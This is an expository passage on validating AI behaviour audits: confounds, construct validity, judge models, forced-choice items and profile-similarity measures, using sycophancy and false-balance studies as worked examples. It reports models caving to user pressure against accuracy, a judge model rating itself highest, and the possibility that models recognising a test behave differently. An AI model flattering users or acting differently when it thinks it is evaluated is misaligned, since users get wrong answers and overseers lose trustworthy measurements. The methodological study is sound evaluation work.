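# Validating multi-dimensional behaviour scores for language models against prompt, domain and baseline confounds

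## What behaviour scores claim and what can distort them

Behaviour scores rate how strongly a language model's responses show some tendency. Examples include sycophancy (going along with a user at the expense of accuracy), overconfidence (sounding more certain than the model's accuracy justifies) and false balance (presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals). Some auditors now score models on several such tendencies at once and offer the results as evidence to people who buy, oversee or regulate these systems. Validation checks whether the scores mean what their labels suggest. Most of its concepts come from psychological testing, where researchers faced the same question about tests of anxiety and intelligence.

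Suppose a tax authority wants a model to answer enquiries from the public. An auditor sends the authority a table that scores ten candidate models on six behaviours: sycophancy, deference to authority, overconfidence, false balance, needless refusal and emotional manipulation. Scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most of the behaviour. Model A scores 2.1 on sycophancy and Model B scores 2.6. These scores suggest that B gives way more readily to a taxpayer who insists on a mistaken rule, and the authority might well reject B for that reason. Whether it should depends on how the auditor derived each score from several hundred responses.

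The City of Amsterdam was in roughly this position when it compared more than 30 models for government use in Dutch. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison. Three of its six dimensions concern the models' answers (factuality, honesty and social bias); the others are energy consumption, cost and the openness of the training data. The researchers interviewed 18 staff members, from data scientists to policymakers. Interviewees struggled to relate raw benchmark numbers to their own use cases and said such numbers would incline them to simply pick the top-scoring model. The city therefore publishes its quality scores as ratings on a five-step scale. These are easier to interpret, but any flaw in the underlying score carries over to the rating.

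The researchers added honesty to Amsterdam's list late, as a separate column, after members of the city's advisory board said in a discussion of factuality that they could accept a model that fails to answer so long as it is honest about its limits. Scoring honesty separately assumes that models can differ on honesty while matching on factuality. Samson and colleagues' finding that high factuality did not imply high honesty among the models they tested supports this assumption. Dividing behaviour into finer dimensions requires more evidence of this kind. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) scores 18 dimensions, five of them varieties of sycophancy, and acknowledges that the instrument has not gone through the fuller validation that some other psychometric work on language models has.

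### The data behind each number

A *behavioural dimension* is a named tendency in a model's responses that an audit scores on a scale. It is *governance-relevant* when someone intends the score to inform a decision on buying, deploying, overseeing or regulating a model. The *construct* is the property that the score ought to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Sycophancy in a model is likewise postulated, because nobody observes it directly. An observer infers it after seeing the model drop correct answers in different settings when users object.

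An *item* is one prompt or scenario that yields one scored response. A *profile* is the list of one model's scores on all dimensions under stated conditions, so a row of the tax authority's table is a profile only if the auditor also states the conditions. Those conditions include prompt format and domain. *Prompt format* is the way an item's content is presented: its wording, the order of the options, the response scale and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). *Domain* is the subject matter or setting, such as medicine, law or customer service.

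Behind the published table, then, lies a much larger one, with one entry for each combination of model, dimension, item, prompt format and domain. Write x(m, d, i, f, s) for the score of model m on dimension d, for item i in format f and domain s. The published number is an average over items, formats and domains:

x̄(m, d) = (1/N) Σ x(m, d, i, f, s)

where the sum runs over the N responses that the auditor collected for that model and dimension. If the auditor wrote 50 items in each of three domains and put every item in four formats, N is 600. Ten models and six dimensions then give 36,000 scores, and the tax authority sees 60 numbers.

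Averaging scores across domains can hide differences that matter. If Model C scores 2 on sycophancy in tax, benefits and health, while Model D scores 1 in tax, 1 in benefits and 4 in health, both average 2. A tax authority should prefer D and a health service should avoid it, but neither can tell this from the averages. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If an auditor doubles the number of health questions, D's average rises to 2.5 even though the model hasn't changed.

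A gap in the design is worse than averaging, which leaves the larger table intact. Many combinations are empty from the start, since a question about drug doses belongs only to medicine, and an auditor may well use a single prompt format throughout. In that case f never varies, and no later calculation on the data can recover how much the format contributed. The format is then a *confound*, a source of score differences other than the construct that the design does not separate from the construct.

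### Four rival explanations

Model B scored half a point above Model A on sycophancy. The obvious explanation is that Model B is more sycophantic, but four others are possible, and each would call for a different decision.

The difference in sycophancy scores may reflect another dimension. If Model A never withdraws an answer, even when the user is right and supplies proof, its low sycophancy score reflects overconfidence. A buyer who chooses it for its independence would then get a model that doesn't accept valid corrections.

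Prompt format could produce the same gap. Every item in the audit ends with a question about whether the model agrees with the user and lists "yes" before "no", and Model B tends to choose whichever option comes first. If the order is reversed, B scores below A.

The domain could instead be responsible. Suppose two thirds of the items concern medicine, where B has little knowledge and yields easily, but on tax questions B yields no more often than A. The score then reflects a real tendency in B to yield on medical questions, but it would be a mistake to extend the result to a tax helpline.

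The last confound is *baseline behaviour*, which is how a model responds when the feature under test is absent, including general habits such as verbosity, agreement or refusal. Suppose Model B changes its answer in 30 of 100 conversations after the user objects, but also in 25 of 100 when the user only repeats the question in a neutral tone. Most of what looked like caving to pressure is then general instability in the model's answers.

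These explanations can operate together, and they can also cancel each other out, so that two models with equal scores differ in the construct. They are also plausible. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that measures how often a model gives way when a scripted user objects. SycEval's developers had reported that models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after, and attributed the difference to timing. But at the two weakest of the benchmark's four levels of objection, only the early version names a specific alternative answer, so timing and naming changed together. Gupta and colleagues call this a template confound because it is in the prompt template and would affect any model tested with it.

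Gupta and colleagues built the missing condition, a late objection that does name an answer. Naming an answer alone raised the share of responses that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both versions named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five combinations of model and task format. The researchers tested small open-weight models from two families, and they do not claim to separate the effects of naming and timing in SycEval's published figures, which come from proprietary models and pool all four levels. The effect sizes may well not carry over to those models, but people can easily credit a difference to one feature of a test when it comes from another.

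The same audit shows how baseline behaviour affects a score. A model can change its answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a model that starts out wrong more often has more chances to make the second, harmless kind of change. A rate that pools both kinds can therefore shift with the choice of questions, even when sycophancy does not differ. Gupta and colleagues recommend a separate rate for each direction.

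### Reliability and validity

Cronbach and Meehl gave the general form of this reasoning. In their example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the test only to predict sweating needs no further justification. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic aspiration and that ambitious students sweat over exams. If it measures aspiration, threatening the students' money instead of their grades should give different results, and scores should correlate with vocational aims. If the correlations with vocational aims are negligible, it is fairly safe to reject the aspiration explanation. Evidence for *construct validity*, the extent to which a score measures its intended construct, accumulates through results that the intended interpretation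 predicts and competing interpretations do not.

*Reliability* is a more modest property than validity. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. It treats the two as regions of one continuum. Running the same items on the same model twice is at the reliability end. Rewording the items is somewhat closer to the validity end, and comparing results from the scripted items with human ratings of real conversations, for example, is much closer.

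A language model's scores can change even between nearly identical versions of a test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a case in which researchers had reported human-like moral preferences in GPT models. When Oh and Demberg later changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. The scores therefore lacked parallel-forms reliability, the psychologists' term for stability across equivalent versions of a test.

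*Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. If Model B really is more sycophantic than Model A, it should score higher both on multiple-choice questions with a scripted objection and when human readers judge its free-text advice. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different constructs do not agree more than the constructs warrant. Some constructs, such as sycophancy and deference to authority, should correlate somewhat. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool for depression. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a tool that actually tracks anxiety could appear to measure depression, and clinicians who relied on it could choose the wrong treatment.

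Psychologists have discarded tests because their scores correlated too strongly with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at .29 to .48. The scores were therefore no evidence of a separate ability. Similarly, an audit that scores sycophancy and deference to authority separately may not be measuring two distinct behaviours.

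Campbell and Fiske added that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its scores depend on both its content and its procedure. *Method variance* is the variation that comes from the procedure. It can make two columns of scores correlate even when the behaviours have little in common, as when a rater's general impression of a person affects every rating. Campbell and Fiske cite a study of teachers in which ratings of intelligence and of voice quality correlated .63. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix is designed to separate the effects of content and procedure, using the correlations among several traits that are each measured by several methods.

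How much of this evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets lighter requirements for a model used as a research tool, for example to label text, but requires reliability, convergent and discriminant evidence when the model itself is being evaluated. Lin also stresses that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the instrument itself. Model B's 2.6 might support the claim that B dropped more correct answers than A on this set of questions, but not a forecast about taxpayers.

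### Why repeatable scores can still be wrong

Repeatability is the easiest of these properties to demonstrate. An auditor could count how often a model writes "you're right" and get the same total every time, but that total would measure only the use of a phrase.

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) reports a less obvious case, using submissions to the European Commission's public consultation on its planned AI regulation, later the AI Act. Of the 857 submissions, 348 included both free text and survey answers rating the stakeholder's concern about safety, concern about rights and view of the importance of explainability, each from 0 to 5. A language model, Qwen3.5-397b-A17b, scored the texts five times on the same three topics and scale.

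The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation between 0.994 and 0.996 (1 means complete consistency), a level few human raters could match. But when Batzdorfer and Santagiustina compared the model's scores with the survey answers, the correlations were 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey question on explainability (0.162) as with the question on rights. The evidence for both convergent and discriminant validity was therefore weak.

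Wording accounts for part of the gap between the model's scores and the survey answers. The prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who raises safety in a submission to a regulator expresses concern about it, so the model's scores distinguished poorly between strong and very strong concern, while the survey answers still varied. Business associations also voiced more concern in their public texts than in the survey, and public authorities voiced less. Random error would not produce this pattern, which plausibly reflects how organisations present themselves in public, although Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not infer strategic intent.

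Correlations remained low after the researchers revised the prompt. They asked the model to predict the survey answers directly, and gave it a fuller description of the scale and worked examples from the validation sample. Correlations then ranged from 0.046 to 0.163. The researchers call this a marginal improvement, but the highest correlation was lower than before.

This study covered one model, one consultation and a set of texts written by people, so its figures are not direct evidence about any audit of model behaviour. Its reasoning still applies to audits because auditors often use a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's responses, to do the same job as the annotator in this study. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt share any misreading that the prompt causes, so agreement between the runs cannot reveal it.

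Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that the survey was also an imperfect standard, because question wording and the wish to look good shape survey answers too. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem in psychiatrists' ratings, which may sample a trait no better than the test that researchers want to check against them. The consultation data show that the two procedures are not interchangeable. Determining which is closer to a stakeholder's actual concern would require a further measure that shares neither the survey's wording nor the public setting of the submissions.

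## How model outputs become dimension scores

Auditors turn a model's text into a number in two main ways. In *forced choice*, the model picks from a fixed list of options, each with a preset score. In *judge-rated scoring*, the model answers freely and a judge model rates the answer against a rubric. Bosnjakovic's audit used forced choice to score 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions between February and June 2026.

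The first version of the audit covered nine dimensions and described its method as "latent trait estimation", which in psychology means fitting a statistical model that infers an unobserved trait from the pattern of answers. The revised version doubles the number of dimensions and withdraws that description. Bosnjakovic now states that he fitted no such model, did not estimate how well each item separates respondents, and did not test how many dimensions the data contain. He did borrow the forced-choice format and the practice of fixing each option's score in advance from psychometrics. Results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

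### From a definition to a number between 1 and 5

Each dimension starts as a specification file that defines the construct, describes the two ends of the scale, names the topic area and sets out a five-level rubric. Fourteen of the 18 dimensions have one end that denotes a failure, such as sycophancy or false balance. On 13 of these, a higher score means more of the failure. The fourteenth is a second version of false balance with the scale reversed. The other four dimensions record a leaning on a contested subject, such as economic inequality or existing institutions, where Bosnjakovic treats no position as correct.

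Several language models then write the items, each a passage of two to four sentences with four blanks. One blank, the probe, has five options that span the five levels of the rubric. The other three are decoys, whose options are unrelated to the dimension. For example, an item for deference to authority might describe a retired judge who phones a tax helpline and insists that all home-office costs are deductible. The probe would be what the adviser does next, with options running from reading out the exceptions (level 1) to confirming the rule because a judge would know (level 5). The decoys would be the day of the week, the drink on the adviser's desk and the colour of the folder.

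Judge models next rate how well each item measures its construct. An item gets the minimum rating if a decoy is relevant to the dimension, or if the dimension's name or a synonym appears in the text. Only items whose average rating reaches a set threshold go into the test, which leaves 118 to 258 items per dimension.

This takes little human effort, but models both wrote and approved the items. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that test sets written by a language model favour that model, and that the effect grows when the model also does the grading. In their main testbed, machine translation, the bias was strong enough that each model ranked itself first. Using several item writers, as Bosnjakovic did, should reduce the bias, but may not remove it if the writers share habits of phrasing with only some of the tested models.

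During testing, software relabels the blanks so that nothing identifies the probe, and shuffles the options within each blank. The tested model fills in all four blanks at temperature 0, which makes it return its most probable answer and so vary little between runs. The software then reverses the shuffle and looks up the level of the option chosen for the probe, ignoring the decoy answers. If the model had the adviser confirm the judge's rule, the item scores 5.

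To compare developers, Bosnjakovic pools the scores of each developer's models. He counts a difference between two developers as meaningful only if it meets two criteria. It must pass a significance test, corrected for the number of pairs compared on that dimension, and the averages must differ by at least a fifth of a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.2). The size requirement matters because each developer contributes several hundred scores from only three or four models. The significance test treats these scores as independent, but scores from the same model resemble one another, so the p-values are too small.

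Of 230 possible pairs, 79 met both requirements. The largest gap on authority-weighted sycophancy was between Mistral at 1.94 and Anthropic at 1.59 (d = 0.479). A randomly drawn Mistral score is higher than a randomly drawn Anthropic score about 25 percentage points more often than it is lower. The difference is real enough on these items, but most scores for both developers are near the low end of the scale. Moral sycophancy produced the most meaningful pairs (11), with Meta at 2.03 and Anthropic at 1.48, while overconfidence produced none.

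### Reversing the scale

Bosnjakovic ran two checks on the instrument. The first was a pole reversal on the false balance scale. Originally, 1 meant weighing evidence appropriately and 5 meant treating unequal claims as equal; the reversed version swapped these meanings. If the scale's direction doesn't affect the scoring, an average of x on the original should become 6 − x on the reversed version.

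When the scale was reversed, the five developers that appear in every run stayed in the same order, but their scores did not mirror exactly. OpenAI's 1.32 should have become 4.68 but came out at 4.51, and Meta's 1.67 should have become 4.33 but came out at 4.12. Both looked about 0.2 points worse on the reversed scale, which is more than half the original gap between them. A buyer could still use the ranking, but a rule such as "reject any model above 1.5" could give different answers depending on which way the auditor had written the scale.

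The two versions also used different items, 175 in one and 174 in the other, so the shift may come from the new passages rather than the reversal. The tested model gets five shuffled options without numbers, so its prompt doesn't indicate which end of the scale is which. The check therefore examines only whether the item writers produce an equivalent test when they receive the reversed definition.

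Reversal does more work in questionnaires, where the respondent sees the scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality inventory that mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first and rejects the second. A respondent with a habit of agreeing endorses both. Writing F and R for the average answers to the two kinds of statement, on a scale with midpoint 3, they estimate

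trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

response bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything gets a neutral trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1. By this calculation, response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

Shuffling the options in Bosnjakovic's audit stops a preference for the first option from pushing scores towards one end of the scale, but the preference still pushes them towards the middle. A model that always chose the first option would land on each level about equally often and average close to 3, the midpoint. Most models score below 2 on most of the failure dimensions, so a model that chose partly by position, or partly at random, would look worse on all of them. Reversing the scale cannot expose this, because the midpoint stays at 3. Such a model would keep its poor rank on the reversed scale,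 just as a model that really is prone to false balance would.

### Removing the decoys

The other check concerned the decoys, which are meant to make it harder for a model to recognise what an item is testing, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The first version of the audit reported that, without decoys, the number of significant differences between pairs of models rose from 8 to 18, and the Kruskal–Wallis H, a statistic that tests whether several groups differ, rose from 27.7 to 45.7. It concluded that decoys prevent models from recognising that they are being tested, but add noise.

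That comparison was uneven because the run without decoys contained more items. H equals N − 1 times the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the models, where N is the number of scored responses. If that share stays the same and N grows by 65%, H also grows by about 65%, which matches the increase the first version reported. More items can also raise the count of significant pairs, because they make existing differences easier to detect without making them larger.

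In the revised version, Bosnjakovic reports no evidence from a controlled comparison that decoys shift the scores. This doesn't show whether the models recognise the test, because the scores would look the same if they recognised it in both conditions or in neither.

### What the agreement between dimensions means

The audit's main result is Bosnjakovic's ranking of five developers on each of the 14 failure dimensions, from 1 (least failure) to 5 (most). Anthropic came first or second on 13 dimensions, and Meta came last on 10. The average ranks were 1.64 for Anthropic, 2.29 for OpenAI, 2.79 for Mistral, 3.79 for Google (Gemini) and 4.50 for Meta.

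Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how far several rankings of the same objects agree. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, describes the calculation. Add up the ranks that each object received, and see how widely the totals spread. If all 14 dimensions ranked the developers identically, the totals would be 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70. If the rankings had nothing to do with one another, the totals would all lie near 42. The actual totals are 23, 32, 39, 53 and 63. Their squared distances from 42 sum to 1,032, and the maximum possible is 1,960, so

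W = 1,032 / 1,960 ≈ 0.527

W runs from 0 to 1, but its value under pure chance depends on how many rankings there are, so it is easier to interpret after conversion into an average correlation. For p rankings, the mean of all the pairwise rank correlations is

r̄ = (pW − 1)/(p − 1) = (14 × 0.527 − 1)/13 ≈ 0.49

The 14 dimensions therefore tend to rank the developers similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.49 between pairs of rankings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. If all the rankings were independent, agreement this strong would be very rare (p = 6 × 10⁻⁶). But rejecting that null hypothesis shows only that at least some of the rankings agree with some others, as Legendre explains.

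Some agreement among the rankings was bound to appear because some of the dimensions overlap. Five of the 14 are forms of sycophancy (authority-weighted, emotional, epistemic, moral and general deference). Two more are false balance and its reversal, which gave identical rankings. W can be recalculated for parts of the list from the published ranks, but only the W values for the full list and for the leanings in this table are Bosnjakovic's own.

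| Rankings included | W | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 failure dimensions | 0.527 | 0.49 |
| 13, without the reversed duplicate | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| The five forms of sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| The eight other failure dimensions | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| All 14, with Meta left out | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Three dimensions that record a leaning | 0.289 | −0.07 |

The five forms of sycophancy inflate the overall agreement somewhat, but the eight remaining dimensions still agree with one another more than chance would explain. The forms of sycophancy correlate at 0.64 with one another and at 0.48 with the other eight dimensions, which are supposed to measure something else. That overlap makes it harder to treat sycophancy as a separate behaviour. The correlations are coarse because there are only five developers to rank, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.48 is weak evidence of a real difference.

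Bosnjakovic interprets the agreement as a consistent difference between developers. In this view, the 14 dimensions are distinct behaviours, and some developers train their models more thoroughly against all of them. Emotional calibration and false balance, for example, could be unrelated except that the same company worked on both.

The same numbers are also consistent with a *general factor*, a single source of variation that raises or lowers a model's scores on many dimensions together. On every failure dimension, one of the five options is the best answer according to the rubric. A model that is good at spotting the best-looking option will do well on all 14 dimensions, whether the passage concerns flattery or evidence. In that case, the audit's 14 scores would all measure something like general competence at multiple choice.

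Two further results are consistent with this second reading. In Bosnjakovic's comparisons of successive model generations within four developers, the later generation scored lower in 26 of 30 cases, as one would expect if newer models are simply better at finding the right option. The agreement also disappears on the three leaning dimensions that cover all five developers, where there is no right option to find. Neither result is conclusive, because developers could equally well have reduced each failure separately between generations, and they have less reason to coordinate on political leanings. Three rankings are also too few to show much.

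Legendre holds that W suits rankings that are all "meant to estimate the same general property of the objects", such as those from several judges scoring one wine competition. An auditor who summarises 14 dimensions with a high W is therefore using a statistic designed for cases where all 14 measure the same property. Choosing between the two readings requires testing for a general factor in the scores of individual models, and five developer ranks are not enough for that test.

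Bosnjakovic's five options all lie on one dimension and run from good to bad, so picking whatever sounds best always produces a good score. This makes the general factor more plausible than it would be in a stricter forced-choice test, such as the one in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026). In that test, the respondent says on a seven-point scale which of two statements from different personality domains describes it more accurately. Two language models had rated the paired statements as about equally desirable, so picking whatever sounds best gives no consistent advantage.

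Ranks also ignore the size of differences. On conflict de-escalation at the cost of truth, all five developers average between 2.22 and 2.29. Anthropic ranks fourth there, its only rank below second, but with differences this small the rank means almost nothing. This dimension still counts as much towards W as moral sycophancy, where the developers differ by more than half a point.

### How much one model can move a developer

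Meta's last place is largely due to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It scores 2.23 on false balance, while Meta's two other models score 1.44 and 1.34. The three average 1.67, the worst of any developer, but the two larger models alone average 1.39, slightly better than Anthropic's 1.42. Without the small model, Meta also rises from fifth to third on emotional sycophancy, but it stays last on moral sycophancy, emotional calibration and defensiveness about machine consciousness.

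Bosnjakovic includes the small model, arguing that organisations using Meta's openly available models will run such a model to save money. That is true of some organisations, but the developer's average is a poor guide for a tax authority choosing between two named models, because variation between models of the same developer was about as large as variation between developers. The ratio ranged from 0.84 on false balance to 2.09 on moral sycophancy. He therefore treats the developer's position as a starting assumption, to be replaced by measurement of the specific model.

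*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also makes a developer-wide signature look less dependable. It compared nine models on 20 dimensions taken from psychological questionnaires. The models differed on 19 of the 20, but variants from one provider did not necessarily share a profile, and provider family alone did not explain the pattern. The scores came from self-descriptions rather than responses to scenarios, so the study does not directly contradict the audit.

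### Free responses and a judge model

In judge-rated scoring, the tested model writes its own answer and a judge scores it. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 21 prompts to 18 models. One prompt assumes that the Earth is flat and asks for help planning a drone flight to Antarctica's "ice wall". The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, received the prompt, the full response and a rubric, and returned a score with a written justification. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, where a sycophancy score of 1 means complete resistance to sycophancy.

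Among the larger models, scores ranged from 0.25 for Grok 4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. The judge therefore gave itself a perfect score. That score may be deserved, since a model from another developer received the same one, but the study's design provides no way to check. With 21 prompts spread over four broad areas, each behaviour's score is also based on very few responses. Llama 3.1 405B shares the top place here, while its developer, Meta, comes last in Bosnjakovic's audit. Both results can be right, because the three Meta models in the audit do not include Llama 3.1 405B.

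The rubric defines what counts as the behaviour. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chat assistants that remember their users, has a judge score sycophancy about values from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less sycophancy. A response earns 0.7 or more by acknowledging that opinions are subjective and presenting several valid perspectives. That seems right for matters of taste, but a model that presents several perspectives on every question, even those with a well-supported answer, would do well on this rubric and badly on a measure of false balance. An auditor who used both would find a trade-off between avoiding sycophancy and avoiding false balance, partly because of how the criteria are worded.

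Rubrics for the same label can differ just as much. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) brings together several measures of sycophancy. One is how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and another is how often it mirrors a user's opinions on politics, philosophy or language technology. For open-ended advice, GPT-4o judges whether the response validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. A hesitant model that never gives direct guidance would score as sycophantic on the guidance criterion even if it never agreed with users.

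Agreement among judges is less reassuring than it might seem. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ten models rated responses on six items, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items move together, exceeded 0.92 for every model. A judge that scored all six items from one overall impression of the response would also reach a high alpha. If judges share a preference, such as for long or polite answers, that preference adds shared variation to all the dimensions they rate.

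Forced choice removes the judge from the scoring, though in Bosnjakovic's audit judges had already selected the items. But it also restricts the model, which has to choose one of five continuations that someone else wrote, even if it would otherwise have asked the caller a clarifying question or declined to answer. The model also isn't talking to a user. In the invented tax item, it decides how an adviser in a story treats a judge, and nobody is pressing the model itself to agree.

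This last difference could matter a good deal for sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models assess people's actions and opinions, both as independent evaluators and in direct replies to the person concerned. In the direct replies, all seven shifted systematically towards more agreeable or non-committal positions. Filling in a blank about a third party looks more like the independent evaluation, so a forced-choice audit may well understate how sycophantic a model is in conversation. It could also rank models wrongly if some shift more than others.

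Some studies use both procedures. *SyPS* (2026), which examines how sensitive sycophancy scores are to the prompt, counts a fixed verdict of "agree" as sycophantic on one set of statements and uses a GPT-4-based judge to label free answers to another set of questions. Because both the questions and the scoring differ, either could cause a gap between the two results. To find out how much the scoring procedure contributes, researchers would need to test the same models on the same situations with both procedures.

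## What correlation, distance and similarity measures each detect

When two procedures score the same models, how closely their results seem to agree depends on the measure an auditor uses. Two lists of scores can correlate perfectly even if every score in one is two points higher than its counterpart in the other. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares dimensions or models, which people often confuse because both comparisons use the same table of scores.

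### Comparing dimensions and comparing models

In a table with one row per model and one column per dimension, comparing two columns is relevant to discriminant validity because it shows whether models that score high on sycophancy also score high on, for example, deference to authority. Comparing two rows shows whether two models have similar profiles, which matters when someone wants to replace one with the other.

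The Pearson correlation works for both:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

In a correlation between columns, x and y are the scores on two dimensions, and i runs over models. In a correlation between rows, x and y are the scores of two models, and i runs over dimensions. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

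The two comparisons can give very different results on the same data, as these three invented profiles show:

| Profile | Sycophancy | Deference to authority | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The sycophancy column correlates at 0.94 with deference and 0.87 with overconfidence, and deference correlates at 0.65 with overconfidence. The rows for models A and B correlate perfectly, but those for A and C correlate at −0.5. The columns correlate mainly because B scores lower than the other two models on every trait. This doesn't affect the row correlations, because the formula first subtracts each model's average.

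A general factor also produces high column correlations and mostly drops out of row correlations. So finding that models have very different profile shapes does not show that the dimensions are distinct.

If a judge model rates every response on every dimension, the auditor can correlate two dimensions across responses as well as across models. The two correlations may even have opposite signs. A single answer is rarely both sycophantic and a needless refusal, so sycophancy and needless refusal could correlate negatively across responses, yet positively across models if weaker models do more of both. In Bosnjakovic's audit, each item is scored on only one dimension, so no response has two scores to correlate.

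The *Spearman correlation* replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of case i and n is the number of cases. One extreme score can't dominate it, but like Kendall's W it ignores the size of differences. Partial correlation, which holds a third variable constant, extends either measure.

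### Level, spread and shape

Cronbach and Gleser (1953) divided a profile into three parts. *Level* (their "elevation") is the average of the scores. *Spread* (their "scatter") is how far the scores vary around that average. *Shape* is the pattern of relatively high and low dimensions that remains after removing level and spread. Profile A has a level of 4.33, a spread (standard deviation) of 0.47 and a peak on overconfidence.

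Euclidean distance responds to all three parts:

d = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

It grows with the number of dimensions. If two models differ by 2 points on every dimension, their distance is 3.46 with three dimensions and 8.49 with 18. The root-mean-square difference, or RMSE when one profile serves as the standard, divides by the number of dimensions k before taking the root:

RMSE = √[(1/k) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

This gives a typical difference in scale points, which is 2 in both cases. Its square splits exactly into level, spread and shape:

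RMSE² = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (sₓ − s_y)² + 2sₓs_y(1 − r)

sₓ and s_y are the standard deviations of the two profiles, calculated with k as the divisor. For A and B, the three terms are 4, 0 and 0, so the distance comes entirely from a difference in level. For A and C, they are 0, 0 and 0.67, so the distance comes entirely from a difference in shape.

| Measure | Responds to | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
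| Pearson correlation | Shape | 1 | −0.5 |
| Spearman correlation | Order of the dimensions | 1 | −0.5 |
| Euclidean distance | Level, spread and shape | 3.46 | 1.41 |
| RMSE | Level, spread and shape | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| Cosine similarity | All three, but weakly | 0.996 | 0.982 |

A's closest match is B by correlation and C by distance. B is plainly the best model for a tax authority that wants little of any of these behaviours, but a correlation of 1 with A would not show that. Distance shows the size of the gap but not its direction, because a model two points better than A is as far from it as a model two points worse. The authority therefore also needs the signed differences.

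Row correlations also depend on which way each scale runs. Suppose the auditor reverses the overconfidence scale, so that 5 becomes 1 and 3 stays at 3. A becomes (4, 4, 1) and B becomes (2, 2, 3), and their correlation falls from 1 to −1, while the correlation between A and C rises from −0.5 to 0.94. The distances between profiles stay the same, and column correlations change only in sign, and only where they involve overconfidence. An auditor whose scales run in different directions, as Bosnjakovic's do with the reversed version of false balance, should therefore align them before correlating profiles. Dimensions that record a leaning have no natural direction, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of which end scores high.

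### Why cosine similarity is almost always high

Cosine similarity treats each profile as an arrow from zero and measures the angle between the arrows:

cos = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. But scores from 1 to 5 are all positive, so the arrows all lie in the same corner of the space and the angles between them are small. Written in terms of level, spread and shape, the formula shows how little room remains:

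cos = (x̄ȳ + r·sₓs_y) / √[(x̄² + sₓ²)(ȳ² + s_y²)]

If both profiles average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the product of the averages is 9, while the term that contains the correlation lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The cosine is therefore 0.946 when the profiles have exactly opposite shapes and 1 when the shapes are identical. Even two long profiles of random whole numbers from 1 to 5 would have a cosine of about 0.82. A report that two models' behaviour profiles are "98% similar" by cosine therefore gives almost no information.

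Subtracting each profile's average from its scores, known as *centring*, fixes this problem. The averages in the formula become zero, which leaves the Pearson correlation, so the cosine of A and C drops from 0.982 to −0.5. Centring also discards level, so the auditor must report it separately. Centring differs from subtracting a model's score in a neutral baseline condition.

### Overlapping dimensions and whole distributions

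Euclidean distance counts the same difference twice if two dimensions overlap. An audit with five varieties of sycophancy gives sycophancy up to five times the weight of a behaviour that it scores once. *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

d_M = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)]

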